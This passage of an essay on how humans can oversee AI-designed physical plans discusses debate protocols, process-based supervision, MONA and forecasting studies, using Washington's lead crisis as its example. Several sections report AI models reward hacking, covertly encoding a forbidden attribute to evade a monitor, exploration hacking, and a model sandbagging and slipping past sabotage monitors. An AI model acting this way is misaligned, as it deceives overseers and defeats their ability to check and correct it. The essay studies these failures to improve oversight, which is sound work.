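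The same thing could happen with a dam. A proposer supports the design with 200 load calculations, one of which is wrong. An experienced opponent may know that a dam this thin cannot hold that much water, but not know which calculation is wrong. If the rules require the opponent to name it, the judge will approve the bad design. If the judge instead accepts the opponent's general suspicion, the judge will also reject sound designs with 200 correct calculations, because the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

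### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task in debate. One system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim to dispute and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judge decides at the last step.

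In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with the earlier ones in the direction the prover named. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest prover who finally exposes a lying estimator gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

In the dam example, the estimator no longer has to find the bad calculation. It can give each of the 200 calculations a 99.5% probability of being correct and the design as a whole a probability of zero, because exactly one calculation is certain to be wrong. If the prover can't identify the wrong one either, it cannot reliably point to a badly mistaken probability, and its expected gain from the lie is close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs computing power comparable to the prover's, provided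 that each claim splits into only a few parts. The first published version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the six co-authors found and fixed by changing a definition.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. It shows that training with these rewards pushes the prover towards correct answers, but not that a judge will be right about a particular plan. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that train a model to be honest from methods that catch a false statement when the model makes it. An overseer who has to approve one water plan needs assurance that false statements will be caught, or very good grounds for trusting that training has made the model honest.

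The theorem also assumes that the two systems have very similar abilities. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, asked what happens if the prover can tell where the flaw is and the estimator cannot. Irving replied that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may make arguments the estimator has no defence against. He wants the estimator to have access to the prover's reasoning or context, so that it has the same knowledge as the prover. This is close to Christiano's answer to Alfour. If training fails to give the estimator that knowledge, the proof no longer applies.

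### The stability condition

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. To define this exactly, let *ε* be the highest probability that any one sub-claim's answer is wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every value of *ε* and however the errors are linked,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

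A small *ρ* means a robust argument.

Suppose the dam is safe only if 200 independent sub-claims are all true. If each has a 99.9% probability of being true, the probability that the dam is safe is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If each has a 99.8% probability, the result is about 67%. No engineer can tell 99.9% from 99.8% in a judgement about soil or concrete, yet the difference lowers the probability that the dam is safe by 15 percentage points. The worst case is when the errors never occur together, because then their probabilities add up. With 200 errors of 0.1% each, the total is 20%, so *ρ* is 200.

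If two-thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that most support it fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Here *ρ* is 4, so a 0.1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 0.4% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

Li and colleagues use the same condition in a newer protocol with stronger guarantees. The proposer splits a claim into parts and states an answer to each. The opponent calculates *ρ*, the sensitivity of the conclusion to these answers. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, weighted towards those that matter most, and the debate continues there until a person judges the last claim. The opponent never needs to know which part is false. In the drug example, a false conclusion means at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies don't hold up, so one random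 pick has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one.

The guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does. But a lie may go undetected in a single debate, so the judge has to run several. The table gives the numbers for arguments with a single level.

| What the conclusion needs | *ρ* | Lowest chance that one debate exposes a false conclusion | Debates for a 95% chance |
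|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 sub-claims true | 200 | 1 in 200 | about 600 |
| A majority true, with two-thirds claimed true | 4 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| Any one of three safeguards working, with all three claimed to work | 1 | certain | 1 |

For the dam, checking all 200 claims directly would be quicker. With two levels the chances multiply, and the number of debates becomes about 120,000 for arguments like the dam's and 47 for arguments like the drug's. Grouping the 200 claims into nested pairs doesn't help, because each pair has a *ρ* of 2, and over eight levels these multiply to 256. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

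### Whether physical plans are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions that matter fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check them. Scientific conclusions rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect these conclusions to be stable. Some claims about physical plans are scientific in this sense. For example, the claim that chloramine produces fewer by-products rested on plenty of experience.

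Safety claims are often different. "The switch will not make tap water more harmful in any other way" is true only if nothing goes wrong with any metal, in any type of pipe, at any pH that occurs in the system. Like a proof, the claim depends on every part, but its parts are empirical and no computer can check them. In Washington, one wrong leaf was enough to make the claim false. Barnes wrote more generally, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, that the condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. She admired the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the examples in which she first found the problem.

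A proposer can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable version exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims, using a method of majority voting that goes back to John von Neumann. But it is hard to know whether the evidence really is independent. Washington's good lead results and the chemistry behind the federal rule both stopped being good reasons not to worry about lead once the water lost its high dose of chlorine, though in 2000 they might have looked like separate reasons. The good results came from water with that dose, and the rule's chemistry left out the mineral that the dose had probably created.

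Engineers can also change the plan itself. Suppose the Aqueduct had added a corrosion inhibitor before the switch, changed one district first, and tested heavily at the tap with a commitment to turn back. If any one of these measures would have prevented serious harm, the claim that the plan was safe would have depended far less on being right about the scale. It would have depended more on whether the safeguards worked and had no shared weakness, which is usually a smaller question with more precedents.

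A protocol rejects an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this errs on the side of safety. That is true when training an AI system, but a city that rejects a new treatment still faces the risks of the old one.

### Why the debate safety case assumes low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The most detailed one for debate is a sketch published in 2025 by the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It covers an AI company that uses an AI system for its own research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

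The sketch depends on four main claims. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. The game rewards correct answers, so the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small. And mistakes at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The last of these concerns the stakes. UK AISI adopts Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting as one in which a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. The team needs this assumption because debate limits how often the system errs, not how bad each error is. Since nobody can tell where human judgement will fail, the sketch treats every remaining error as the worst one available, as if a skilled schemer had chosen it. Safety therefore depends on a setting in which serious harm would take many bad actions.

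Suppose an overseer approves 2,000 plans a year and one in 1,000 approvals is a mistake, or two a year on average. If each plan is a week's timetable for delivering vaccines, the health service loses some vaccine twice a year and corrects the timetables. But if each plan releases a new insect, the two mistakes could cause permanent disasters. Continued training would improve later plans but would not remove the insects already released.

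UK AISI acknowledges that the claims about continued training and tolerable errors both fail when the stakes are high. Its assumption therefore excludes most of the plans that cause the greatest worry, such as releases of living organisms, large irreversible works, and changes to a whole city's water at once. Switching the water one district at a time would turn one large decision into several smaller ones, but only if the harm shows up in the first district before the second one switches.

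One of the team's ideas for extending the case is to have the system produce many candidate plans and to apply the debate to each before anyone acts. The team also wants better evidence that debaters are not holding back. An AI system might avoid using good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them, in which case it would never learn to use them and training would seem to have finished. The team calls this exploration hacking and says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. In a debate about a physical plan, it could lead both debaters to leave a harm unmentioned. The team does not think current techniques support a strong safety argument.

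### Oversight as a matter of degree

Shlegeris, who also wrote the forum essay on scalable oversight as a quantitative problem, thinks it misleading to divide plans into those that people can check and those they can't. He asks how good a check an overseer can buy with a given budget, since spending more on each action lets a review catch subtler faults. Debate and critique are worth having if they catch more for the same money, even if they never provide certainty. He grants that some actions might be too subtle to catch on any budget. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems not far above human ability, and finds it implausible that their harmful actions would escape a review that used the whole project's resources.

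On this view, physical plans have an advantage over code because some major decisions are rare enough to review at length. Suppose a water authority can pay for 2,000 hours of expert review a year. If it has 10,000 routine work orders, each gets 12 minutes, and an AI critic that directs the reviewer to the one doubtful item could help a great deal. A change of disinfectant may come up once in a generation, so the authority could devote the entire year's hours to it and also pay for trials on old pipe.

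Shlegeris also distinguishes having too few checks from getting them too late. In his examples, late checks are a nuisance because AI agents sit idle while waiting for review and training works less well when scores arrive slowly. If a plan's harm takes fifteen years to appear, the only direct check is to wait that long, and an overseer who does this for every plan loses fifteen years of benefits from the good ones.

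## The case for judging how a plan was made instead of what it achieves

An overseer who cannot wait fifteen years for a plan's results has to approve it on other grounds, such as the quality of the work that went into it. In 2022, Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argued that developers should train AI systems by judging their steps and rely on measured results as little as possible.

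People already trust many things they have never seen work. Ought's main example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the sequence of operations that would deploy it. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment, although nobody can go back and look.

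Ought also compares two ways to train an AI system that advises a business on hiring and product launches. An outcome-based adviser learns from the company's returns, so it comes to recommend decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. In a mixed design, an opaque predictor of long-term returns chooses among several decisions that the supervisor likes about equally.

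The supervisor of a process-based adviser can grade a decision the same day, whereas a company that trained an adviser on twenty-year returns would wait twenty years for the first feedback. The process-based adviser also has less incentive to game the results. When a measurement defines success, it may be easier for a capable system to tamper with the sensor, or corrupt the institution that reports the reading, than to do what people wanted.

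The telescope is not a pure example of judging a plan by how it was made. Engineers understood its modules partly because they had tested them on the ground, so their trust in the process rested on the results of many smaller trials. Reasoning about a city's water pipes also depends on earlier tests, and without them a series of sensible steps can still end in a bad plan.

Ought's approach requires breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought concedes that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end against it, which soon leaves the parts with no separate meaning. Programs for vision and language began with structured parts, but end-to-end systems performed much better and replaced them. Ought thought that process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, but mainly because most software contained little machine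 learning.

This pressure can persist even where results take years, because there is usually some quick measure to train against, such as the by-product readings in Washington. That measure may leave out the harm.

### Marking the steps in mathematics

The early experiments used mathematics, where researchers could compare both kinds of supervision against known answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on primary-school problems. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others learned from worked solutions or from people's marks on each step.

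Outcome-based and process-based training led to similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3% in the simplest comparison. The rates of errors in reasoning differed more. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% of those from the best process-based model. These figures are averages over raters who often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters found lowers the figures to 2.1% and 0.5%.

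In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more marking, with about 800,000 marks on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained scoring models to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on marked steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

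These results are weak evidence about physical plans, because the markers in both experiments had help that no reviewer of a water plan can have. Uesato and colleagues showed them a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave them the true final answer. Mathematics is also unusual in that a conclusion must be right if every step is. A physical plan can fail because of a fact that appears in none of its written steps, even if all of them are correct. Lightman and colleagues say that nobody knows how far their result extends beyond mathematics.

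They thought step marks worked better because they show the model where it went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much data this information saves in theory. Their learner sees *n* recorded sequences of *H* steps each, with only the total reward for each sequence. It works out the step rewards that best fit the totals, then learns as if somebody had marked every step. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, its error in valuing a new way of acting is at most about

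*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* / *n*).

Here *C* is the largest ratio, across all steps, of how often the new behaviour takes a step to how often the recorded behaviour took it. By this bound, a task with ten times as many steps may need a thousand times as many records, which is still far from the exponential growth researchers had feared. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder, and that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

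The same formula shows why the conclusion does not apply to the plans that worry overseers most. If nobody has measured the full effects of similar plans, *n* is close to zero. If a plan includes a step that nobody in the records ever took, *C* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the recorded total is the true one, so it does not cover results that a system has gamed or harm that nobody measured. The theorem weakens the claim that marked steps are inherently better data, but it does not address the problem of missing and corrupted results, on which Ought's case rests.

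### Rewarding each step for its prospects

Google DeepMind researchers have since developed a training method to address gaming, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system called the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also strengthens the early steps that made it possible. Agents learn to plan this way, but they also learn multi-step reward hacks, in which two or more steps together earn a reward the designer did not intend, although no step would earn it alone and the first can look harmless.

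MONA cuts the link between late rewards and early steps. Let *s* be the agent's situation and *a* its action. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate result and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

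Suppose an AI system chooses which homes a utility will sample for lead, then chooses the water treatment, and earns a reward if the samples come out low. It could sample many homes with old lead pipes, or mostly newer homes. The overseer slightly prefers the first design and scores it 0.8, against 0.6 for the second. The later reward averages 0.3 with the first design and 0.9 with the second. Ordinary training adds the score and the reward, for totals of 1.1 and 1.5, so the system learns to sample mostly newer homes. Under MONA, only the overseer's scores count when the system learns which homes to choose, so it learns to sample the old pipes. The overseer didn't have to detect the manipulation, but if they had slightly preferred the second design, the system would have learned to choose it under MONA too.

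Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for example by making a bad action look good to the person rating it.

The MONA paper tests the method in three settings. In the first, a language model turned a written request into ten test cases and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

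A second language model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each one without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly encode nationality in its rewrites, which the monitor almost never penalized, and scored higher than it could have otherwise. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and its performance hardly changed when the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality.

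The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent could score twice by blocking the camera with another box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

In a further experiment on the loans, the cheating came back when Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and using its score. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy picked up the hint. Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action seems good to the overseer before it is taken. Because training need not happen in real time, the overseer could still commission a whole research project before approving a type of action.

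### What the method costs

A strict overseer approves only steps that he or she would know how to follow up. This is safe, but the agent can do little that the overseer could not. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to approve any step whose usefulness the overseer can see, including steps he or she could not have thought of. This assumes that judging plans is easier than making them, which Christiano and Wentworth disagree about.

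An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that strong players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They advised more monitoring for those systems and proposed MONA for much more capable ones whose cheating people might not detect.

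A more serious limit for physical plans is that MONA does nothing about harm within a single step. Its designers advise making each step too small to be unacceptably dangerous on its own. A software agent's work divides naturally into many small actions, with a chance to stop after each. But when a city changes the disinfectant in its whole water supply on one day, or a ministry releases an insect, the dangerous part is a single action. MONA doesn't protect the overseer on that decision, so the overseer has to foresee the harm.

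The evidence on MONA also comes from artificial tasks, two of which had only two steps. The original grid experiments used approval computed from the desired behaviour, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined approval that a machine has to learn. In data the original team released for a neural-network version of the task, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers. The best of these runs also had no cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

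This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the poor performance to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it yet. One of his classifiers also learned to predict cheating from labelled examples, so someone had to be able to recognise the cheating first. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise the cheating.

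### What the overseer fails to foresee

All these methods use somebody's judgement of a plan's prospects instead of its result, so a plan can be no better than that judgement allows. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the grid by adding random errors to the approval. Larger errors made the MONA agent more likely to fail at the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and even with large errors they found a planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

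An agent that learns from many examples can average out random errors. But the errors in Washington were shared, so a thousand more ratings from people with the same training would have repeated the mistake.

Judging the process still has an advantage when the overseer is ignorant. Suppose a planner produces 100 designs, and two of them do hidden harm that also gives them the best measured results, perhaps because they skip a costly precaution. A system that picks the design with the best measured result will pick one of those two every time. An overseer who cannot see the harm and chooses for unrelated reasons will pick one of them 2% of the time. Neither can detect the harm, but selecting for the measured result makes a rare fault certain to be chosen. The advantage shrinks if the harmful designs also look better to the overseer, as they might well if they skip a costly precaution.

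Process-based supervision can keep unknown harm near the rate at which well-meaning people cause it by accident. That rate depends on how well anyone can foresee what a plan will do.

### Reasons on paper and reasons in use

A reviewer of an AI system's process usually reads its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The loan experiment shows how that reasoning can mislead. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which in the rigged data meant approval, the model wrote that her debt was very low relative to her income. When it described her as English, with the same figures, the model warned that her margin was extremely low. Both summaries read like ordinary financial assessments, and neither mentions the nationality that caused the difference.

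The written reasoning of the most capable models has recently become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

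Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote less that a monitor would flag. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

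Later designs may make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning is completely hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

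How much the decline of readable reasoning matters depends on what the reviewer wants from the reasoning. If a planner submits load calculations for a dam, an engineer can check them whether or not the system used them to arrive at the design. Likewise, if a planner claims that somebody has tested old pipe in the new water, a reviewer can confirm this with the laboratory. When a harm is unknown even to the planner, a justification that holds up on its own is most of what a reviewer can use. When the planner is concealing a harm, the reviewer needs to learn what the system knew and left out. A sound justification does not reveal that, but readable reasoning might, so its decline weakens process review most in cases of concealment.

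### Forecasters judged on method or on results

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of judgement is an experiment on human forecasters, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). It took place inside a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy alone, the quality of their process alone, or both equally.

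Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the three previous years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the competition, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied what the course taught. Participants received their process scores monthly but did not know exactly which habits counted, so they could not easily inflate their scores.

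Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gave 75% to the correct one would score 0.125. The table gives the score of each group's averaged forecasts and how often other forecasters changed their predictions after reading a justification from that group.

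| What people answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two possible answers, a person who always gave about 63% to the correct one would score 0.277, and a person who always gave it about 59% would score 0.330. The gap widened over the ten months. It was much smaller for individuals, and there was no overall difference on a second measure of accuracy between people held accountable for accuracy and people held accountable for process. Another group, accountable to nobody, scored 0.411, but that comparison is weak because those people had joined by another route and had no training.

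The result is awkward for Ought, because the organisers had better grounds for their process score than most overseers will have. In all three groups, people who reported more use of the course's guidelines made better forecasts. Yet the group judged on process, which had the most reason to use the guidelines, forecast worst. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, expecting people who answer for their process to stick to standard practice and people who answer for results to experiment and find out what works.

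The justifications are also a warning, because people held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive ones. But when a reader changed a forecast in response, accuracy improved no more than it did with the other groups' justifications. The persuasion did no harm here, since about 85% of the changes improved accuracy. A planner that learned from its overseer's approval would face similar pressure to be persuasive, and nobody could check its arguments against results for years.

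But tournament participants who were held accountable for accuracy received a score about three times a month, on questions with clear answers, and had ten months to learn from it. Plans whose effects come late don't provide that feedback. Nobody can hold a planner to account in 2026 for effects that will arrive in 2041. Chang and colleagues say their findings may not hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using results when they come quickly, but it gives little reason to think that results could replace process review when they come slowly. The group held accountable for both accuracy and process did nearly as well as the one held accountable for accuracy alone, so an overseer might lose little by asking for sound reasons as well as early results.

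### Whether a better review would have caught the lead

Washington had a kind of process review, since EPA had agreed to the lower minimum pH. A reviewer in 2000 who asked whether the Aqueduct had followed accepted practice would probably have approved the plan, because accepted practice was based on the same incomplete knowledge that everyone had.

A reviewer who insisted on testing the new water in old pipe might have done better, and the trial would have been a small burden compared with what Washington went through. It would probably have shown the problem within months, since lead at the city's taps was over the limit in the monitoring period that ended eight months after the switch. But the trial would have needed pipe with its old scale intact and water with a pH as low and unsteady as Washington's. In water with a steady, high pH, the same pipe might have released little lead, and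 the trial would have missed the problem.

The result of such a trial, on a few lengths of pipe, is itself a small outcome, and it was the most useful thing a process reviewer could have demanded before the whole city changed over. If an AI system had designed the trial and earned credit when its plan passed, it would have had a reason to choose a steady pH, like the model that wrote its own test cases. Following MONA, the overseer would first have people judge the design, asking only whether it would expose a harm, and would give the planner no credit for passing.

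The missing samples of 2001 would have been easier to detect, because that required no chemistry or foresight. An audit could have found them about a year before WASA notified EPA of the high lead. That would have been too late to prevent the first months of exposure, but it could have shortened the years of exposure that followed.

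## Can anyone foresee what a plan will do?

Someone would have had to suspect that Washington's old pipes mattered before ordering a trial on them. A reviewer who judges a plan by its steps relies on forecasts like this, and so does an AI critic that objects to a step. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot check plans, partly because they forecast badly. Researchers have measured how well people and AI systems predict the results of research projects and laboratory experiments. One proposal would replace most of the forecasting with proofs about an explicit mathematical model.

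### Experts judging ideas on paper

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed research ideas about language models from proposal to result. The ideas came from an earlier study, where experts wrote some and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest. Expert reviewers in that study scored all the ideas from the written proposals. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea on a topic they preferred, without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

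The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, for 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored higher on all four measures, and each lead was statistically significant. After the projects were carried out, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Three became significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, which is weaker evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent. The firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell further, by between 1.0 and 2.0 points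 compared with at most 0.6 for the human ideas, and that difference was significant on every measure.

Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they had results, and noticed weaknesses they had missed when reading only the proposals. The reviewers had overrated the AI proposals in particular, so an overseer who finds an AI system's plan more impressive than the engineers' own plan should probably discount that impression.

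The average scores for human ideas held steady, but reviewers could still have misjudged individual ideas, because overrating some and underrating others can cancel out in an average. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

This was a small study of an AI model from 2024, and its final scores are only informed opinions. The projects were software experiments that one person could finish within three months. I doubt reviewers would do better with a plan for a river, but the study didn't test that.

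### Predicting laboratory results

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models and a group of specialists could predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training, and the models had no web access. Each question described an experiment and required a multiple-choice answer, a short answer or a number.

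The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the specialists about 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the set and offered three or four options, so random guessing on those alone would have earned roughly 10% to 13% overall. The specialists did worst in chemistry, at 8.8%, compared with 26% in physics.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads Scale Labs' ranking for this benchmark with 25.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems' accuracy.

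The specialists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on questions they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They were more accurate, though, on the questions that the specialists had rated predictable, so an overseer might let people decide which questions to put to a model.

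The specialists could rarely be so sure. They scored 20% overall, so if their accuracy was at least 5% at every rating, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the group they answered with 80% accuracy. Even in that group, where they thought the result followed from known principles, one prediction in five was wrong. Washington's lead may have been an error of that sort.

### Confidence and the option to refuse

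An overseer can always refuse a plan rather than act on a forecast, so knowing which forecasts to trust can be more useful than having forecasts that are right more often.

Suppose a ministry receives 200 plans, of which half are good. A good plan gains one unit of benefit, a bad one loses four, and refusing a plan leaves things as they are. If *p* is the probability that a plan is good, the ministry should approve it when

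*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4,

which means when *p* is above 80%.

One adviser is right about 70% of the plans and equally confident about all of them. Another is right about only 59%, but is sure about 40 of the plans, is right about 38 of those, and admits to guessing on the rest.

| | Equally confident adviser | Selective adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 140 of 200 | 118 of 200 |
| Plans recommended with confidence | 100 | 20 |
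| Good plans among them | 70 | 19 |
| Result of approving them | 70 − 120 = −50 | 19 − 4 = +15 |

Following the more accurate adviser would leave the ministry worse off than refusing every plan, but following the less accurate one would leave it better off.

Calibration alone is not enough, though, because an adviser who gave every plan a 50% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated here but no help. The adviser's stated confidence also has to be higher for good plans than for bad ones. SciPredict's specialists managed this, but even their most confident predictions, at about 80%, would only break even at these stakes.

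Plans with higher stakes require more certainty than any of these studies has found. If a bad plan would do 99 times as much harm as a good one would do good, the ministry needs to be more than 99% sure that a plan is good before approving it. To show with 95% confidence that an adviser who claims to be 99% sure is wrong no more than one time in 100, the ministry would need about 300 such predictions in a row to be correct, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. A planner of medicine deliveries could build that record within a year or two, but a planner whose effects take fifteen years to appear could not.

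### Newer systems with tools and time

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and gave them far more help. Each AI agent had up to eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor, and access to the web. In each task, the agent had to rank a set of candidates, such as twelve solvent mixtures, by a measured outcome that only a separate grading program could read. One hundred tasks came from recent papers, and the rules forbade the agents to use those papers' results. Another 16 came from unpublished laboratory work, so the agents could neither remember the results nor find them online.

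The score for each ranking depends on *d*, the gap between a candidate's predicted and measured positions. With *n* candidates and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. With four candidates, swapping the top two gives a score of 0.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the public tasks, 0.478, but its provider's safety filter for biological risk stopped it on 56 of the 100 tasks, including every one in medicine. An overseer judging a biological plan might therefore be unable to use the highest-scoring model. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 tasks and scored 0.431 at its medium setting. A typical run by any of the models put 64% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

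These scores may understate how well the agents can predict the results of ordinary experiments. Tu and colleagues left out comparisons where a model could simply extend a trend, and chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's trial runs. On the 16 unpublished tasks, which were not selected that way, 12 of the 13 combinations of model and settings ranked the results significantly better than chance. This is good evidence that current AI systems have some foresight about unpublished experiments.

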